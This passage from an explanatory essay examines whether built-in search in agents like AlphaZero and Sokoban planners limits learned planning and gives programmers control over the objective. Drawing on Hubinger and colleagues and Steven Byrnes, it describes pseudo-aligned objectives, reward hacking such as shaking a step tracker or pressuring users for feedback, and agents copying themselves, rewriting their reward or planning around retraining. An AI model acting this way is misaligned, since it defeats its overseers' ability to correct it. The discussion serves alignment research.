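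Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict where the agent would walk and in which direction it would push each box. Over the whole board, these predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The plans improved when the agent had to wait five steps before acting, which gave it 15 more rounds of computation. In some examples the agent started with a short route and replaced it with a longer one when the short route turned out to be blocked.

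To test whether the plans controlled behavior, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short and a long solution, then altered the network's activations to encode a plan for the long one. Altering the last layer this way made the agent walk the longer path in 98.8% of attempts and push a box along a longer route in 80.6%. Random alterations of similar size succeeded in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively.

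Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of the mechanism in another network of the same design. The network stores its plan in groups of activations called path channels, each representing movement in a particular direction. Learned connections extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. When a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase the last few steps, so that another path can replace it. Where paths conflict, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other.

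Erasing the information that path channels carried over from earlier steps cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other channels cut it by 10.5%. There were more path channels than other channels, but erasing this information from an equal number of path channels still cut the share by 41.3%.

The network builds, revises and chooses between plans, which is closer to search than anything the Leela studies demonstrate. It is less clear whether the network is a mesa-optimizer, because competition between activations can select a good path without a separate objective that scores the paths.

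The recurrent design probably helped, because it lets the network extend a plan by reusing the same connections at each step, whereas Leela has to do everything in a single pass through 15 layers. But recurrence may not be essential, since Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban agent with a non-recurrent network.

### The missing comparison

Leela shows that a network can learn to look ahead by imitating a search, even if it will later play with the help of one. The Sokoban agents show that a network can also learn to plan without a search to imitate. These results don't show whether built-in search makes a network learn more or less planning, because the networks also differ in their game, design and training.

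Jenner and colleagues mention a chess network that is similar to Leela in design and strength, but that Ruoss and colleagues trained to play without MCTS. It learned from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional engine that relies heavily on search, so it too learned to reproduce a search's results and may not be a better control.

A direct test would train matched networks with and without built-in search and measure the look-ahead inside each. No known study has done this, so the claim that built-in search reduces the pressure toward learned search remains untested. The MuZero variants of Hamrick and colleagues, which differ in how training uses search, come closest. Their tasks include Sokoban, so researchers could examine such networks with probes like those Bush and colleagues used.

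Such a test would also have to separate the two effects of search. One group of networks could train without search. A second could train with a search that helps choose moves but supplies no targets, so that the network learns only from game results. A third could learn to match the search's output, as AlphaZero does. If built-in search removes the incentive to learn a second planner, the second group should look ahead less than the first. If imitating the search creates an incentive to look ahead, the third group should look ahead more than the second. The groups would need similar playing strength, because a stronger network might look ahead more regardless of how search was used in its training.

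## Whether built-in search gives control over the objective

Hard-coded search might also help with the choice of objective. Programmers who write the search decide what it uses to rank its options, and they can train that part separately. In section 3 of their paper, Hubinger and colleagues suggest pairing a powerful hard-coded optimizer with a model trained directly to predict the base objective.

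### Training the objective directly

Ordinary training never scores a mesa-objective itself. Hubinger and colleagues express this in two lines, assuming that the mesa-optimizer always finds the best policy by its own standard:

$$\theta^{*} = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_{\theta})\right), \quad \text{where}$$

$$\pi_{\theta} = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\right)$$

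Here $\theta$ is the network's parameters and $\pi_\theta$ is its policy. In the first line, training picks the parameters whose policy does best on the base objective. In the second, the network picks the policy that does best on its mesa-objective. The mesa-objective affects the training score only through the policy, so two mesa-objectives that lead to the same behavior in training get the same score.

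In one of the paper's examples, an agent earns reward when a lamp is on. The only way to turn on the lamp is to press a button, which takes effect ten seconds later. An agent that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light from the lamp, so selecting agents by their behavior can't distinguish them. The timing of the reward could distinguish them, because the reward arrives with the light, ten seconds after the press.

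A directly trained predictor would have to get that timing right. Suppose it estimates the reward at each moment, and training penalizes the squared error. (The paper doesn't specify a loss.) A predictor that expects a reward of 1 at the press and 0 when the lamp lights is wrong both times, for a penalty of 2 per press. Training on predictions would correct this mistake, but training on behavior wouldn't, because a planner that used this predictor would still press the button as often as possible and earn full reward.

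A wrong objective and a wrong belief can also cancel out. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to minimize the amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It cleans well and scores well until it learns that the dirt still exists. With a separate reward model, training favors accurate predictions "even if a bad prediction would result in a good policy".

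Behavior-based training may even favor a wrong objective. An agent that cared only about the base objective would have to work out, each time it ran, which intermediate goals served that objective. Training can save that work by building the intermediate goals into the mesa-objective. Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. A child who cared only about genetic fitness would have to realize that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later, whereas simply disliking pain takes much less computation. A hard-coded planner with its own reward model removes this incentive, although a small model may still be unable to represent a complicated reward exactly.

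AlphaZero's value output is a partial example of the design, because training penalizes a wrong forecast of the game's result whether or not the forecast led to a good move. The policy output is not directly tied to the base objective in this way.

### The maze with a built-in planner

Hubinger and colleagues caution that, even with built-in search, the training data don't determine what a learned model of the base objective will predict in situations unlike those met in training. Built-in search therefore doesn't guarantee robust alignment by itself.

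The maze with red doors makes a convenient test. Suppose programmers give the agent a perfect route planner and train a simple model to predict the reward for reaching an object:

$$\hat{r} = a \times \text{door} + b \times \text{redness}$$

"Door" is 1 for a door and 0 for anything else, and "redness" is 1 for every door in training. Reaching a door earns 1, so the model fits the training data perfectly whenever $a + b = 1$. Gradient descent starting from zero would settle on $a = b = 0.5$, because the two features always appear together. The table shows the predictions of three equally accurate models in a new maze that also contains a lamp three times as red as any door in training.

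| Object | True reward | $a=1,\ b=0$ | $a=0.5,\ b=0.5$ | $a=0,\ b=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue door | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Red key | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Bright red lamp | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 |

With the second model, the planner heads for the lamp, and would do so even if the maze also had an ordinary red door, which scores 1 under that model. The lamp scores higher than the blue door whenever $b$ is more than a quarter. The search is working correctly, and a worse planner might have missed the lamp and ended up at a door by luck.

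The programmers have a remedy that they would lack with an end-to-end agent. They can show the model a blue door, see that it predicts 0.5, and add that door to the training data with a reward of 1. Together with the red doors, this forces $a = 1$ and $b = 0$. But they have to think of testing color first, and they might miss another feature that every door in training shared, such as a handle.

In a discussion of adversarial training, which looks for situations where a wrong objective can be detected, Hubinger and colleagues estimate how severe this problem can be. If training finds shorter objectives more easily, programmers have to rule out every objective shorter than the right one. There are 1,023 binary descriptions shorter than 10 bits, and about a billion shorter than 30. The first example would eliminate many of them, and later examples can each eliminate many more, but the number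 of candidates doubles with every added bit.

### Access to the objective

After Hubinger and colleagues posted their paragraph on hard-coded optimization to the Alignment Forum, a commenter asked how hard-coding would help if the risk comes from a misaligned objective. One person replied that the paragraph's argument was only about preventing mesa-optimization, and that the next post would discuss alignment.

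Mikulik, one of the paper's authors, gave a different answer, arguing that hard-coded optimization gives programmers more access to the learned objective and more control over it. They could train the objective directly toward a goal they want, or force it into a certain form. If the optimizer were also learned, they would first have to find the objective among the weights of an enormous network. Mikulik repeated that the objective could still be very wrong off-distribution.

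Access to the objective makes some checks fairly simple. Hubinger and colleagues mention work by Ibarz and colleagues, who plotted the true reward against a learned reward over the same stretches of behavior. If one rises steadily with the other, that suggests alignment. Researchers can't draw this plot for an objective they can't locate, and it covers only the behavior they sampled.

The same commenter asked whether a mesa-optimizer's search has to be learned, or only its objective. The paper's loose use of the term in its section on inner alignment suggests that only the objective does, but one of the authors wrote in another forum reply that systems with hard-coded optimization "aren't mesa-optimizers". On this stricter usage, the maze agent has no mesa-objective and can't be pseudo-aligned, but it still goes to the lamp. Hard-coding the search removes the mesa-optimizer by definition,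 but the learned objective still doesn't match the base objective.

Mikulik's answer also assumes that the parts learn as intended, with no further mesa-optimization inside them. Steven Byrnes, who works on the alignment of model-based reinforcement learning, considers this assumption reasonable. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of its world and uses it to plan. The designs that interest Byrnes also have an actor, which proposes actions or plans, and a critic, or value function, which estimates how much reward will follow. (The value of a situation differs from its immediate reward. If an agent earns reward for being high up, the top of a slide has a high reward but a low value.)

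In a discussion of his essay *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023), Byrnes wrote that he felt entitled to assume that the world model and the value function would be separate data structures. Each might be an unreadable mass of numbers, but programmers would know where it was stored, what it did and how training updated it. He thought that a world model was quite unlikely to secretly contain a complete planning agent and that programmers could effectively prevent this, though both judgments depended on the system's details.

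Another participant thought the labels were misleading. A critic has to predict what the actor will do in order to estimate future reward, and an actor has to predict what the critic will rate highly in order to choose well, so each may develop its own planning and partial model of the world. The actor may also end up pursuing something other than a high rating from the critic.

The chess evidence partly supports this objection, since Leela's policy output looks ahead by itself and usually conflicted with the value output in the "forgotten" puzzles. Those puzzles were selected for the network's mistakes, so we can't use them to estimate how often the two outputs conflict. But they show that correcting a value function doesn't automatically correct a policy trained alongside it. If a system acted on its policy output alone, it would have no search to override that output.

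Byrnes has also endorsed a more ambitious use of access, which is to find particular concepts in the world model and set their values by hand. He lists several obstacles. Programmers would need to know which concepts to value and how much, and a concept that works in familiar cases may fail when the system considers an unusual plan. The system may lack the right concepts early in its learning. Its own intentions may also be especially hard to identify with interpretability tools, because programmers can't show it an intention and see which neurons respond.

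### When search corrects the value function

In AlphaZero, a wrong value estimate doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong move, because the search can check it. In a forum dispute about whether AlphaZero optimizes its reward, the main disagreement was over how far the search prevents wrong estimates from causing wrong moves.

One participant argued that built-in search does give control over the objective, because MCTS converges on the best move as the tree grows. With enough search, every line ends in a finished game, which the rules score exactly, so the network's errors no longer affect the choice of move. On this view, the network then only makes the search faster by providing shortcuts. The participant pointed out that MCTS programs would give up pieces or territory when they were ahead to make a win more certain, and took big risks when they were behind. This matched their reward, which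 counted wins and ignored the margin.

Suppose the value output for a position is 0.8, though the position is a forced loss. If the next nine visits all end in finished games scored −1, the average falls to −0.82. After 99 such visits, it is −0.98.

The other participant replied that training a network on a reward and searching with the network's estimates doesn't mean the whole system optimizes the reward. It might optimize something that was correlated with reward in training, such as capturing pieces. This participant would have agreed if most of the optimization power came from searching on the true reward, but didn't think it did in AlphaZero.

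Built-in search gives more control over the objective near the end of a game than at the start. With 30 legal moves in each position, there are 900 sequences of two moves and 810,000 of four, so AlphaZero's 800 simulations per move could explore only a small fraction of the possible continuations. Early in a game, nearly all its evaluations came from the network, while near the end many came from the rules. The argument from unlimited search is sound, but a practical search often stops before the game ends.

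The search also needs the true rules and the true reward, and more computing power can't replace either. If MuZero's learned model of a game wrongly predicts that a move wins, a deeper search finds better ways to reach the imaginary win. Outside games, the reward may depend on something no program can look up before acting, such as whether a person will be pleased. The search then has to rely on a prediction at every depth, and searching deeper doesn't remove that prediction's errors.

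### When the planner exploits the value function

Byrnes is mainly concerned that a system could cause a disaster even when every part performs its function. The planner proposes plans, the critic rates them, and the system carries out a disastrous plan because the critic rated it highly.

Byrnes's 2023 essay concerns an architecture proposed by Yann LeCun that resembles the design of Hubinger and colleagues. A planner looks for actions that keep a cost low. A hard-wired module computes the immediate cost, and a trainable critic predicts future costs. LeCun wanted the hard-wired module to be unchangeable so that the agent wouldn't drift toward bad behavior. He wrote little about how the module would make an agent care about people, so Byrnes sketched a version. People would label video frames for things such as whether nearby humans are happy or in pain. A network would learn to predict the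 labels, and programmers would then freeze it and install it in the module.

This creates two off-distribution problems. The frozen network has to score scenes unlike any that people labeled, and the critic has to predict those scores for plans unlike any that the agent has tried. Both are harder than ordinary prediction problems because the planner looks for low costs, and some of the lowest will be mistakes. Freezing the network stops it from drifting but also preserves its errors. In one of Byrnes's examples, an agent finds that films of happy people lower its cost, starts making its own, and discovers that certain odd textures lower the cost even more.

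Byrnes returned to the subject in April 2025 with *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He was responding to David Silver, a lead author of the AlphaZero papers, and Richard Sutton, who expect future agents to learn mostly from their own experience. Silver and Sutton suggest a reward function that adapts to the user. If someone asks to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and the user's feedback would adjust the combination over time. Silver argued on a podcast that an agent that started to cause distress would detect this from the feedback and change course, though he said making this safe would take an enormous amount of research.

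Byrnes agrees with the direction of research but not with the safety plan. Part of his objection is that hard-coded search doesn't address outer alignment. An agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker, and a perfect reward predictor would rate that plan highly. The agent could also pressure people into giving good feedback. In *Foom & Doom 2*, published that June, Byrnes expects such failures to become serious in the next generation of AI because programmers write reward functions in code rather than in natural language.

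The other part concerns the learned value function. A planner consults it before acting, and the real reward arrives only afterward. In a board game this order is harmless, because a lost game becomes training data. But if an agent carried out a plan to copy itself to outside computers or rewrite its reward function, the correction would come too late. As a human parallel, Byrnes points out that many people avoid an addictive drug they would find rewarding because they don't want to become addicted, and that some people with an addiction take medication that blocks the reward. From the reward designer's point of view, the learned values have overridden the reward.

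A commenter suggested that developers may have to solve reward hacking anyway before they can build extremely capable systems. Byrnes expects the usual cycle of testing an agent, finding a fault and retraining to keep working for some time. He thinks it will fail once an agent can foresee the retraining and plan around it. Separating the planner from the value function doesn't prevent this, but it gives researchers a specific component to inspect while an agent is still too weak to plan around them. Byrnes thinks a solution probably exists but says nobody has one yet.

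### Built-in search in current systems

Byrnes and his opponents were mostly discussing future agents, which he describes as having more in common with MuZero than with the large language models that dominated AI in 2025.

Those models mostly lack the parts that the design requires. Silver and Sutton write that training on human feedback avoided the need for value functions, because human judgments replaced machine estimates, and that reasoning in human terms reduced the need for world models. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 then added reinforcement learning on chains of thought, the written reasoning that a model produces before its answer. If such a model abandons one approach and tries another, it is following a procedure that training reinforced and no programmer wrote. This is closer to the learned search that Hubinger and colleagues worried about than to the hard-coded search they proposed,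 although a model can compare options in writing without explicitly representing an objective.

Programmers can read a written chain of thought, but it doesn't give them a separate value function to test or retrain. Byrnes thought in April 2025 that language models still got most of their abilities from imitating text, and a small but growing share from this kind of reinforcement learning. His comparison predates the leading models of 2026, so it doesn't show whether any of them also run a search that programmers wrote.

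Built-in search remains most useful where programmers can supply exact rules and an exact score, as in board games. It also suits formal mathematics, where a proof checker can test every step. One forum commenter proposed combining a brute-force proof search with a model that suggests useful intermediate results. A bad suggestion would waste time, but it couldn't make the checker accept a false theorem. The commenter still saw an inner alignment problem, because the model would influence which theorems the system tried to prove, and the checker doesn't test whether those were the right ones to pursue.
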